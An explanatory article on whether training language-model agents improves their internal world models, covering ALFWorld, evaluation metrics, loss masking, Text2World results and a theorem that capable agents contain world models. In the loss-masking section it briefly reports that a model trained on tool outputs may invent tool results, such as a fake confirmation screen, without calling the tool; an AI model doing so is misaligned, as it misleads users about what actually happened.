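# Agent training and world models: whether teaching a language model to act improves its internal picture of the environment

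## What agents, trajectories and world models are, and how each is measured

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over several turns. At each turn it reads a text describing its situation, writes an action, and receives a new text reporting what happened. Its environment is the setting it acts in, such as a web browser, a computer terminal or a simulated kitchen. In agent training, developers improve these models by fine-tuning them on records of interaction or rewarding them for finishing tasks. A world model is knowledge of how an environment works that lets an agent predict what an action will change.

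In some experiments, a model trained to act also becomes better at stating or predicting how its environment works. The two abilities may depend on the same mechanism inside the model, but there are also more mundane explanations. Which explanation fits depends on what the training text contained, which parts of it the model was trained to produce, and how the experimenters tested for a world model.

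### One task in ALFWorld

Much of the evidence comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) derived it from a visual simulator of 120 rooms, giving each scene a text equivalent. The training set holds 3,553 tasks of six types. In one type, "heat and place", the agent must find an object, warm it in the microwave and put it somewhere. Here is how an attempt to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can might go, once the agent has found an apple.

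| Observation | Action | Next observation |
|---|---|---|
| An apple is on the countertop | take apple 1 from countertop 1 | The agent now holds the apple |
| The agent holds the apple | go to microwave 1 | The microwave is closed |
| The microwave is closed | open microwave 1 | The microwave is open, with an egg inside |
| The microwave is open, with an egg inside | heat apple 1 with microwave 1 | The apple is hot |
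| The apple is hot | go to garbagecan 1 | The agent is at the garbage can |
| The agent is at the garbage can | put apple 1 in/on garbagecan 1 | The task is complete |

The exchange at the open microwave comes from *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026); the other rows are the game's own templates, filled in. Agents usually write some reasoning before each action. In a similar apple task printed in *SAPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, a small model writes that it must first find an apple, then walks to the dining table. A trajectory is the whole record of an episode (task, observations, reasoning and actions).

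*State2State* (2026) trains agents in the game ALFWorld and reports that the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. If the game cannot carry out a command, it returns only the message "Nothing happens". Shridhar and colleagues note that an agent with no randomness in its choices then tends to repeat the same command.

Experimenters can make the game much easier by printing the admissible commands at every turn. Che and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, with and without this list. Before any further training, it completed 11.48% of attempts with the list and 0.02% without it. Without the list, 98% of its steps executed no action. Some failures like these are grammatical errors, and others are attempts at things the kitchen did not allow at that moment. The list therefore supplies both correct phrasing and part of a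 world model, namely which actions are currently possible.

Those success rates are pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Its companion, pass@64, is the share solved at least once in 64 attempts. For a task with n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random all fail. A task solved twice in 64 attempts therefore scores 3% on pass@1 and 100% on pass@64. With the list of commands, the same untrained Qwen model reaches 56.20% on pass@64, so more than half the tasks were already within its range and much of the trouble was reliability. A rise in pass@1 alone may mean only that the model has become more consistent at tasks it could sometimes solve. A rise in pass@64 means that new tasks have come within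 reach, though trying a wider range of actions could achieve that without any better understanding of kitchens.

### Learning from trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning teaches by imitation. The developer collects trajectories, often successful ones from a stronger model or a scripted expert, and adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). But a trajectory mixes text that the agent wrote with text that the environment returned. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, separates them with the chain rule of probability. For one turn, leaving the task description inside the history,

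log P(action, next observation | history) = log P(action | history) + log P(next observation | history, action)

The term log P(action | history) is the policy, the agent's way of choosing what to do. The term log P(next observation | history, action) is a predictive model of the environment. Next-token training on the full text trains both.

Developers usually drop the environment term by applying a loss mask, so that only tokens the agent wrote count towards the training error. In the microwave example, training raises the probability of the heating command but does not target the sentence reporting that the apple is hot. *WebDancer* (2025), which trains an information-seeking web agent, masks observations to keep outside feedback from interfering with learning, and cites earlier findings that this improves performance and robustness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement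 learning after pre-training, warns that a model trained to produce tool results may invent them instead of calling the tool, for example by writing out a plausible confirmation screen.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) argues the other side. Apart from a normalising factor, its training loss is

− [ Σ log P(action tokens) + λ Σ log P(observation tokens) ]

With λ = 0 this is the standard method, and with λ = 1 both kinds of token count equally. The concern in the paper is that imitating a single expert command can overwrite what the model learned in pre-training about the consequences of actions. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because invented tool results are mainly a risk when the model keeps writing after its own action. Software that stops the model there and inserts the real result should remove much of that risk.

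The model still reads masked observations to choose its next action. *ACC* (2026), a paper on long-context training, points out that these observations receive gradients indirectly, through later tokens that count toward the loss. A model imitating good trajectories could learn a good deal about microwaves this way, because knowing the state of the kitchen makes the expert's next command easier to predict. But training never directly corrects it for predicting the next observation wrongly.

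Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The model attempts tasks itself, and training makes whatever worked more likely. A common algorithm for agents is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the rest:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

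If an agent attempts the apple task eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Eight is the group size that *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses for ALFWorld. Wolfe's *Agentic World Models* explains that every token the agent wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training therefore reinforces any pointless detours in a successful attempt along with the steps that heated the apple. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

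This loss normally excludes observation tokens too. According to Lu and colleagues, the resulting model learns which actions lead to high rewards but gets little supervision on what those actions do to the environment. In reward-only training, where the model is scored only on finishing the task, any improvement in its predictions is a by-product. In prediction training, developers train the model to predict what the environment will return after an action, and hope that its actions improve as a by-product.

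### Four tests for a world model

Formally, a world model is a transition function, P(next state | state, action), which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the agent's action. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with an agent, which takes a goal and an observation and produces an action. They also warn that the term's meaning varies between fields, so a vision researcher may judge a world model by the fidelity of its generated frames, while a reinforcement learning researcher may judge it by whether it improves task performance.

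ALFWorld makes the function concrete, because underneath the prose the game keeps its state as a set of facts in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a player standing next to a closed microwave that contains a mug:

at(player, microwave), in(mug, microwave), closed(microwave), openable(microwave)

Opening the microwave replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave) and leaves the other facts unchanged. The agent sees only sentences generated from part of this list of facts, and those sentences might not mention the mug until the door opens. An agent that knew the rules perfectly could therefore still fail to predict that the mug would appear.

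**Writing the rules.** The most literal test is to have a model write down the transition function. A PDDL rule lists an action's preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and its effects, the facts it changes. To open a microwave, the player must be next to it and it must be closed; afterwards it is open. The benchmark Text2World tests models on such descriptions, and its result for agent-trained models is one of the disputed joint gains. A missing bracket can make a file fail even if its content is right, and a model that has only become better at writing well-formed code will score higher without understanding the environment any better. A correct file also doesn't show that the model applies the rule when it acts.

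Che and colleagues test a language model's world model by asking it to predict the next observation, given the task, the history, the current observation and an action. A separate language model compares the prediction with the game's actual observation and marks it right or wrong. It is instructed to ignore wording and judge only whether the prediction gets the action's effect right. Accuracy is the share of predictions marked right over 1,200 transitions that were absent from the training trajectories. Before agent training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 45.75% on ALFWorld.

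Hidden contents such as the mug can lower this score, and a run of easy transitions can raise it. Zhu's more basic objection is that a model may predict observations accurately and still miss the aspects of the environment that matter most for choosing an action. The apple task depends on one such aspect: the heating command works while the apple is still in the agent's hand. In the episode from Che and colleagues, a model they had trained on wrong outcomes predicted that heating would fail because there was no apple in the microwave. It issued the command anyway, and the command worked.

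Both tests measure explicit world-model accuracy, meaning how correctly a model states the rules or predicts a reply when asked.

A language model's picture of its environment can be tested without asking it questions, by checking whether it gives valid actions higher probability than invalid ones. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on plans for two puzzles with fully known rules, one about stacking blocks and one about flying packages between cities. They stopped each test plan at a random step, listed every possible next action, and calculated the average log probability the model gave to each action's tokens. A plan passed only if every valid action ranked above every invalid one.

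This measure does not depend on the model's skill at writing rules. Its weakness is that an agent's probabilities reflect which actions it prefers as well as which are possible. For example, picking up a block and putting it straight back down is legal, but a model trained to reach goals by the shortest route may give it almost no probability. A low score can therefore mean either that the model doesn't know the rules or only that it prefers a narrow range of actions.

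**Probing the activations.** An internal world representation is information about the environment's state and rules in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, whether or not the model can put that information into words. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs the probability that some fact holds, such as whether the action just read is valid. Emami and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest. They report F1 scores because invalid actions often made up more than 90% of the cases, so a probe that always answered "invalid" would have had high accuracy. F1 combines the share of actions labeled valid that really are valid with the share of valid actions that the probe finds, so a probe that always answers "invalid" scores zero.

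Ranking and probing can give different results for the same model. After fine-tuning on near-optimal plans, the models passed the ranking test on about 9% of block-stacking plans, while probes predicted from their activations whether actions were valid, with F1 scores close to 1. The activations therefore contained information that the output probabilities did not reflect. This does not show that the models planned with that information, because a probe is separate from the model and may detect information that plays no role in choosing actions. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly test for a causal link between these representations and the model's predictions. Such a test would alter the activations that the probe reads and check whether the model's choice of action changes accordingly. Showing that fine-tuning created the representation would also require a comparison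 with probes on the model before fine-tuning, since pre-training may have already put the information there.

### Three readings of a joint gain

Suppose that after agent training a model completes more household tasks and also predicts more accurately what it will observe after each action in the kitchen. On the shared-mechanism reading, both improvements come from the same transition function, which the model has learned to represent better and uses to choose its actions.

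The model may also have learned to choose commands and to predict replies separately. Trajectories contain both the commands that work and the replies that follow them, so a model could learn either skill without relying on the other.

Both gains may instead have a common cause that has little to do with knowledge of kitchens, such as cleaner formatting, greater general competence, or a readiness to try something else when stuck. The untrained Qwen model in Che and colleagues' study could improve a lot in these ways, since it failed to execute an action on 63% of its steps even when shown the admissible commands.

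The readings imply different results when an experimenter corrupts only the environment information in training, for instance by pairing each action with the outcome of a different one. A more drastic corruption sets the reward by coin flip, so the reward carries no information about predictions or actions. The table shows the results expected under each reading, compared with the same training on correct information.

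| Reading | Wrong outcomes as training targets | Reward decided by coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | Prediction gets worse and task success falls with it | No gain in either |
| Separate abilities from the same data | Prediction gets worse; task success holds if the training still shows which actions work | No gain in either |
| Common cause | Task success gains survive; prediction keeps only what it owed to format or general competence | Some gain survives |

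If a model trained on wrong outcomes still succeeds at almost as many tasks, its success cannot have depended much on accurate prediction. A drop in task success is harder to interpret, because training on false outcomes might harm the model in ways unrelated to its picture of the environment. It therefore matters how large the drop is, and whether task success falls more in the conditions where predictive accuracy falls more.

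## A first test: agent training and the writing of formal world descriptions

In February 2025, Hu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-70B, an open language model from Meta, on agent trajectories, then asked it to write formal rules for 101 environments from plain-English descriptions. A parser rejected every file the model wrote before the training and accepted eight afterwards. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen et al., 2025) interprets this as a sign that skill at acting and at modelling the world go together. The gain is probably not due to chance, but most of it, perhaps all, could come from better-formed code.

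### From a description to a rule

The rules have to be in PDDL, the planning language in which ALFWorld keeps its hidden state. One of the test environments is a grid of places with locked doors, where a robot picks up keys and opens the way. The model gets a short summary of this world, a list of predicates (the kinds of fact that can hold in it) and a list of actions. The predicate (conn ?x ?y), for example, means that places x and y connect, and the question marks show that x and y are variables. About the action "move", the model learns only that it takes the robot from one place to another. The reference answer, with shorter variable names, looks like this:

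```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (place ?from) (place ?to)
                     (at-robot ?from) (conn ?from ?to) (open ?to))
  :effect (and (at-robot ?to) (not (at-robot ?from))))
```

The move is possible only if both parameters are places, the robot is at the first, the two connect, and the second is open. The effect puts the robot at the second place and removes it from the first. Hu and colleagues told their annotators to leave such conditions out of the descriptions, so the model must infer that a robot can't walk through a closed door or be in two places at once. This inference is the part of the test closest to world modelling, while getting the predicates right is nearer to copying because the description supplies them.

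The trained model had never acted in these environments; its training trajectories came from kitchens, web shops and databases. So the test measures a general ability to turn descriptions into rules. A model could understand the ALFWorld kitchen much better after training and still score no higher on this test.

To build the benchmark, the team collected 1,801 PDDL files from public repositories and planning competitions. They removed near-duplicates, very large domains and files that did not parse, and six computer science graduates wrote descriptions for the rest. After two experts checked the work, 103 domains remained. Two serve as worked examples for prompts, which leaves 101 for testing.

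The most basic score is executability, the share of files that a standard PDDL parser accepts. Despite its name, it doesn't involve running any plans. *PDDLCoder* (2026), which introduces a related benchmark, points out that Text2World doesn't check whether plans would work in the generated domain. Textual similarity is based on how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's file into the reference, and a score of 100 means the two are identical. The F1 scores compare the two files piece by piece, with separate figures for predicates, parameters, preconditions and effects.

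Suppose a model writes the rule for moving but forgets (open ?to). It has listed four conditions, all correct, and missed one of five, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.8:

F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.89

The robot can now walk through locked doors, but the score is still high, partly because two of the conditions only check that the locations are places.

Only files that parse get an F1 score above zero, so no model's average F1 can exceed its executability.

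### What the model practised

The trajectories came from AgentInstruct, a dataset that Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, assembled from six tasks.

| Task | Trajectories | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 538 | Queries or edits a database in SQL |
| WebShop | 351 | Searches a simulated shop for a product |
| ALFWorld | 336 | Does household chores in a text game |
| Knowledge graph | 324 | Answers questions from a store of linked facts |
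| Operating system | 195 | Runs commands on a Linux machine |
| Mind2Web | 122 | Picks the next step on a web page |

GPT-4 played the agent in most of the 1,866 trajectories and wrote a thought before each action. Zeng and colleagues kept only attempts that earned the full reward, or at least two thirds of it on Mind2Web, where even GPT-4 struggled. None of the six tasks calls for PDDL, but the published prompts for the operating-system and database tasks, which supply 39% of the trajectories, require commands to be in a fenced code block, set off by lines of backticks. The Text2World prompt requires the same format for PDDL.

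Zeng and colleagues trained their own models on a mixture in which only a fifth of the examples came from AgentInstruct. The rest were ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, from a public collection called ShareGPT. As is usual, they excluded the environment's replies from the loss. Hu and colleagues name AgentInstruct as their training data but don't report the mixture or the loss mask. If they used the same mixture, four fifths of LLaMA-2's training examples were general chat.

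The recipe improves acting. Zeng and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model went from completing 6% of ALFWorld tasks to 86%. Hu and colleagues do not report a task success rate for the model they trained themselves, so the evidence for the acting half of this joint gain comes from Zeng and colleagues' earlier paper.

### Eight files out of 101

Hu and colleagues tested the model before and after training, each time with and without corrections. In the runs with corrections, the model saw the parser's error message and had up to three chances to fix its file.

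| Score (%) | Before | After | Before, with corrections | After, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executability | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 9.9 |
| Predicate F1 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Parameter F1 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Precondition F1 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Effect F1 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Textual similarity | 48.7 | 65.6 | 48.6 | 47.9 |

The number of whole files that were executable rose from zero to eight, and to ten with corrections. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of all eight changes going the same way would be about 0.8%.

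Textual similarity, the only score here that does not depend on the parser, rose by 17 points without corrections, but the gain vanished with them. The trained model's corrections fixed two files but left the whole set much less similar to the references than its first drafts were. The similarity score of CodeLlama-34B, another Meta model, also fell sharply, from 34.2 to 7.6, so this may be a common failing of weaker models, which perhaps return a fragment instead of the whole file. The result is still odd for a model that has just been trained on trajectories full of feedback. GPT-4o-mini fixed 24 files using the same error messages.

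Similarity is a poor measure of understanding. The untrained LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 83.6 on it, close to the 84.3 of DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall on the benchmark. But LLaMA-3.1-70B wrote no executable files, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 73.

Hu and colleagues conclude that performance on agentic tasks and world-modelling ability are positively correlated. They started from LeCun's argument that a good agent needs a strong internal representation of the world. They call the gains unexpected, and reasonably so, because the model got better at writing PDDL even though the agent tasks contain no practice in it. Better general programming skill is not an obvious explanation either, because Zeng and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on a standard Python test, dropping from 30.8 to 28.7.

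### How syntax alone could lift every score

The untrained LLaMA-2-70B's zeros on the original test can't measure its knowledge of the environments, because it also scored zero when it was given the rules. Hu and colleagues tested it on a second set of descriptions, which state each action's preconditions and effects outright. For the grid world, they state that a move needs a connection and an open destination, and that the robot then leaves its old position. The model only had to translate the English into PDDL, but it still scored zero on executability and on every F1, with and without corrections.

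Any training that taught the model to produce a few valid files would have raised all the F1 scores at once. The errors that make a file invalid can be trivial. Hu and colleagues sorted the syntax errors of a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that a third came from omitting the opening declaration of the domain's name and another 23% from omitting the declaration of the language features the file used.

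Dividing F1 by executability gives a rough way round the problem, because the result is the average F1 among the files that parsed.

| Model | Executability (%) | Precondition F1 (%) | Average among files that parsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, agent-trained | 7.9 | 6.1 | 0.77 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 7.9 | 4.9 | 0.62 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.8 | 11.3 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on PDDL | 52.5 | 31.5 | 0.60 |
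| LLaMA-3.1-70B, fine-tuned on PDDL | 48.5 | 39.9 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 37.4 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two examples in prompt | 78.2 | 65.6 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.4 | 45.1 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 57.6 | 0.80 |

By this measure the agent-trained LLaMA-2, a 2023 model, comes close to DeepSeek-R1, at 0.77 against 0.80. But its average covers only eight domains, while DeepSeek-R1's covers 73, and the eight that a weak model can write without errors are probably among the easiest. The correction runs support this, because the two extra files they fixed added only about 0.2 each to the total precondition F1.

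A score around 0.8 can also occur with many wrong rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two examples and three corrections, averaged 0.81 among its 89 executable files. Hu and colleagues checked its output by hand and found only 24 error-free files, though some of the errors they counted were harmless differences in wording.

A comparable figure can't be calculated for LLaMA-2 before training, because it would mean dividing zero by zero. The quality of its rules may have improved, stayed the same or declined.

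The CodeLlama models, versions of LLaMA-2 with further training on code, offer a partial substitute because Hu and colleagues gave them no agent training. The 13-billion-parameter version also wrote eight executable files, with somewhat worse preconditions than the agent-trained model's. This may count slightly in favour of agent training, but the agent-trained model is five times larger and the eight domains may not be the same. CodeLlama-7B, a tenth of the size of LLaMA-2-70B, wrote 18 executable files.

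Practice in PDDL itself helps far more. Hu and colleagues used *AgentGen* (2024), a framework that generates planning environments, originally to train agents on 7,246 trajectories from PDDL-based tasks. With it they produced 601 domains with matching descriptions, then fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1 to write the domains from the descriptions. The 8-billion-parameter model went from no executable files to 53, and the 70-billion one from none to 49, about half in each case. The larger model's preconditions were much better, however. The practice seems to have taught both models the format, with the larger one having more knowledge to put into it. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers used a lighter method of fine-tuning on the larger model.

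Two sample files in the prompt, about a robot gripper and a stack of blocks, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precondition F1 from 37.4 to 65.6 without any training. The samples can hardly have taught it how 101 other environments work, and its average among files that parsed barely moved, so they seem to have helped mainly with formatting. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the same samples. Since help with formatting can add 28 points, it is hard to conclude much from a gain of six.

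### The missing controls

Hu and colleagues compared one model before and after training, which can't show a correlation between acting ability and Text2World scores. For that, they would need to test several models that differ in how well they act and check whether the better agents score higher. To attribute the gain to agent data in particular, they would also need to train the same model on an equal amount of text unrelated to acting and compare the results.

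Zeng and colleagues ran that control for agent tasks. They combined each model's scores on six unfamiliar tasks into one figure, scaled so that the average across models is 1.

| Training | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| General chat only | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Agent data only | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Mixture | 0.67 | 1.40 |

Training on general chat alone produced just over half of the improvement that the mixture produced in the large model, and nearly all of it in the small model. If ordinary conversation can help this much with acting in unfamiliar environments, it could easily account for eight PDDL files. Adding agent data clearly helps the large model act in those environments, but whether it also helps with writing PDDL is unknown.

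Their analysis of errors suggests the same thing. Before training, Llama 2 often repeated itself or issued invalid commands. In one example, it responded to an error by telling the user to write the missing function. Such failures became much rarer after training, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that training activated an ability to act that the model already had. On Text2World, a refusal or a loop of repeated text would also score zero, regardless of what the model knew about robots and doors.

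An easy check would be to give the untrained LLaMA-2 the same two sample files that Claude received. If it then wrote eight valid domains, a longer prompt could have achieved the same result as agent training. A more demanding check would be to corrupt the environment's replies in the trajectories, as later studies of agent training did.

The experiment also changed the agent training and measured the descriptions. It did not improve the model's grasp of an environment and then check whether the model acted better, so it did not test the importance of world modelling for building good agents, which Hu and colleagues take the result to underline in their introduction.

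Other evidence suggests that the two abilities don't always go together. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes Task2Quiz, a test that scores agents separately on completing tasks and on answering questions about the environment. As the tasks get harder, task success drops sharply while quiz scores stay fairly stable. The survey concludes that an agent may complete tasks without truly understanding the world. The results seem to better illustrate the reverse, that an agent may understand an environment about as well as before and still fail in it. In both cases, task success would be a poor measure of the quality of a world model.

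### Reasoning models and newer results

Hu and colleagues also found that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning did best, which might suggest that rewarding success improves world modelling. The finding comes mostly from DeepSeek-R1, whose training centred on problems such as mathematics and code rather than on acting over many turns, so it is not agent training in that sense. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 more executable files than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, but the average precondition F1 among files that parsed was 0.80 for both. Keeping the same average over a larger and presumably harder set of domains may reflect some real gain in understanding. OpenAI's reasoning models are less encouraging, since both o1-mini and o3-mini wrote fewer executable files than GPT-4o at the first attempt, and their preconditions were worse even after corrections.

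These scores are from early 2025, and better set-ups have since raised them considerably. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) raised GPT-4.1-mini's executability from 45.5% to 93.1% by dividing the work among several copies of the model, which look up background knowledge, write the domain and test it. Low scores also depend on the set-up. In the same paper, LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 5.0% when it wrote each file in one go, although the original benchmark had put it at 0.0% even with three corrections. That difference of five files is not far short of the eight that LLaMA-2 gained from agent training.

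In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 1,526 trajectories they had collected, in which a model wrote, tested and repaired world models, some in PDDL and some in other code. They then compared the fine-tuned model with the original model inside the same multi-agent system.

| Score (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | 27.7 | 44.6 |
| Precondition F1 | 16.4 | 17.4 |
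| Effect F1 | 17.8 | 21.5 |

Hu and colleagues credit the training with fewer coding errors and a better understanding of the task descriptions. The results support the first claim much better than the second. Seventeen more files parsed, and if their preconditions had been as good as those in the earlier files, precondition F1 would have risen by about ten points, but it rose by only one. The added files may have covered harder domains, but such a small rise is roughly what one would expect if the training mainly taught the model to write code that parses.

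The strongest models now have little trouble with syntax. For *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 new domains by hand, partly because they doubted the quality of the files Text2World had gathered from the web. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini produced valid PDDL for nearly all of these domains, with up to three rounds of syntax correction. On the 16 easier domains, the researchers also tested whether plans made with the model's rules worked under the true rules and vice versa, and no model passed this test on more than five domains. On the eight hardest domains, the most common fault was a rule that permitted too much, usually because it lacked a precondition, like the robot that can walk through locked doors.

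*ExeWorldBench* (2026), a study of 3D scenes, separated the two kinds of failure by experiment. Models write programs that build and animate a scene, and GPT-6 Astra then repairs the technical errors without changing what the programs were meant to do. After the repairs, many more programs ran, but the scores for world modelling improved only modestly. The same procedure would suit the PDDL files that LLaMA-2 wrote before and after agent training. If, after repair, the untrained model's preconditions and effects were as accurate as the trained model's, the gain on Text2World would have come from better syntax.

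## The proof that general agents contain a world model, and its limits

The idea that good agents need world models is much older than LeCun's argument for it. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a version of it in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They showed that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can work out how its environment behaves just from the choices it makes between goals. However, the theorem applies to far more versatile agents than the language models in these experiments. It also does not guarantee that an agent can predict the result of an action when asked.

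### Why acting well might require a model

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. Someone facing a rickety bridge can imagine it giving way and look for another route.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to show that such a model is a necessity. They considered a regulator, such as an airport control tower, that responds to events in the system it controls. The response and the state of the system together determine the outcome, and the regulator succeeds to the extent that the outcome hardly varies. They measured variation by entropy,

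H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero.

According to Conant and Ashby's theorem, the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state in the same way. Suppose one of the best regulators responds to some state in two different ways. If the responses lead to different outcomes, shifting a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not among the best. If they lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them without doing any worse. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, which they call a model of the system.

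The usual criticism is that this notion of a model requires very little. Suppose the aim is to keep a room dark, and its only light is a lamp. The best regulator keeps the switch off whoever comes in. Since it has a fixed response to every state, it counts as a model of the people coming and going, even though it contains no information about them. Richens and colleagues object that the rule could be constant in this way. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021) tries to repair the result with a "less silly" notion of a model. Conant and Ashby knew that "model" could be defined in many ways, and remarked that adjusting the definitions might seem to make almost any such claim true.

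Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that searches for a good sequence of actions before it acts. One module predicts what a sequence would lead to, and another scores the predicted result. But many successful agents are model-free, meaning that they learn to act without a separate module for prediction. Because the proposal is only a design, it can't show that these agents are missing something.

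### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition function with a bounded error in each probability, so a behavior such as keeping a lamp switched off does not count as one.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), that never change. The agent always sees the full state. It can also eventually get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. A kitchen with breakable plates fails this last condition, and so does a computer on which the agent can delete the only copy of a file.

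The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these as sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare its chances of success at each. The proof relies on such choices because they show which outcome the agent treats as more likely.

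The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

This is the regret bound, and δ is the failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent could achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice in the same situation.

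They then prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any depth n greater than 1. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n. Nothing here depends on how the agent works inside or how anyone trained it. The proof also needs only a small set of specially constructed goals for each transition, although the theorem's statement covers all goals up to depth n.

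### Recovering a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a wet glass with a probability of 0.7. To recover this number, an experimenter gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- press the green button, then try to pick up the glass ten times and succeed at most k times
- press the red button, then try ten times and succeed more than k times

The buttons only make the robot commit itself before it sees any results. They have no effect on the gripper, and any two different actions would work. The experimenter repeats the question with increasing values of k and notes which button the robot presses.

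The best possible robot always picks the likelier alternative. With k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of more is 65%, so it presses red. With k = 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it presses green. The switch comes at seven, and the estimate is

P̂ = (7 − ½) / 10 = 0.65

With a hundred tries, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695, only 0.005 too low.

A less capable robot might switch at the wrong point. If δ is 0.5, it can pick the less likely alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. With ten tries, it might switch at six, seven or eight, giving an estimate between 0.55 and 0.75. With a hundred tries, it must switch between 68 and 72, which narrows the range to 0.675–0.715. If δ is 0.1, it must switch at the same point as the best robot in both cases.

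Each try adds two sub-goals (gripping the glass and getting a particular result) and the button adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. These are the maximum errors that the theorem allows for the gripper:

| Tries | Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

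If the goals include a hundred times as many tries, the maximum error falls by a factor of ten. Cutting the failure rate from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces that error by only about a quarter, so the length of the goals usually matters more in this formula.

Rare events are an exception to the theorem's apparent strength. Suppose one grip in a hundred breaks the glass. With a hundred tries and a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error is just over 0.01, which is more than the probability itself. The robot could treat breakage as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. (Glass that stays broken would also violate the assumption about irreversible mistakes, so this robot needs a supply of new ones.)

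The experimenter recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. A binary search over k cuts the number of questions from a hundred to about seven for a goal with a hundred tries. Unlike a linear probe, the method needs no access to the agent's activations and no labelled examples. Richens and colleagues point out that with a probe trained on labels, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent or in the probe.

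### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The theorem doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability.

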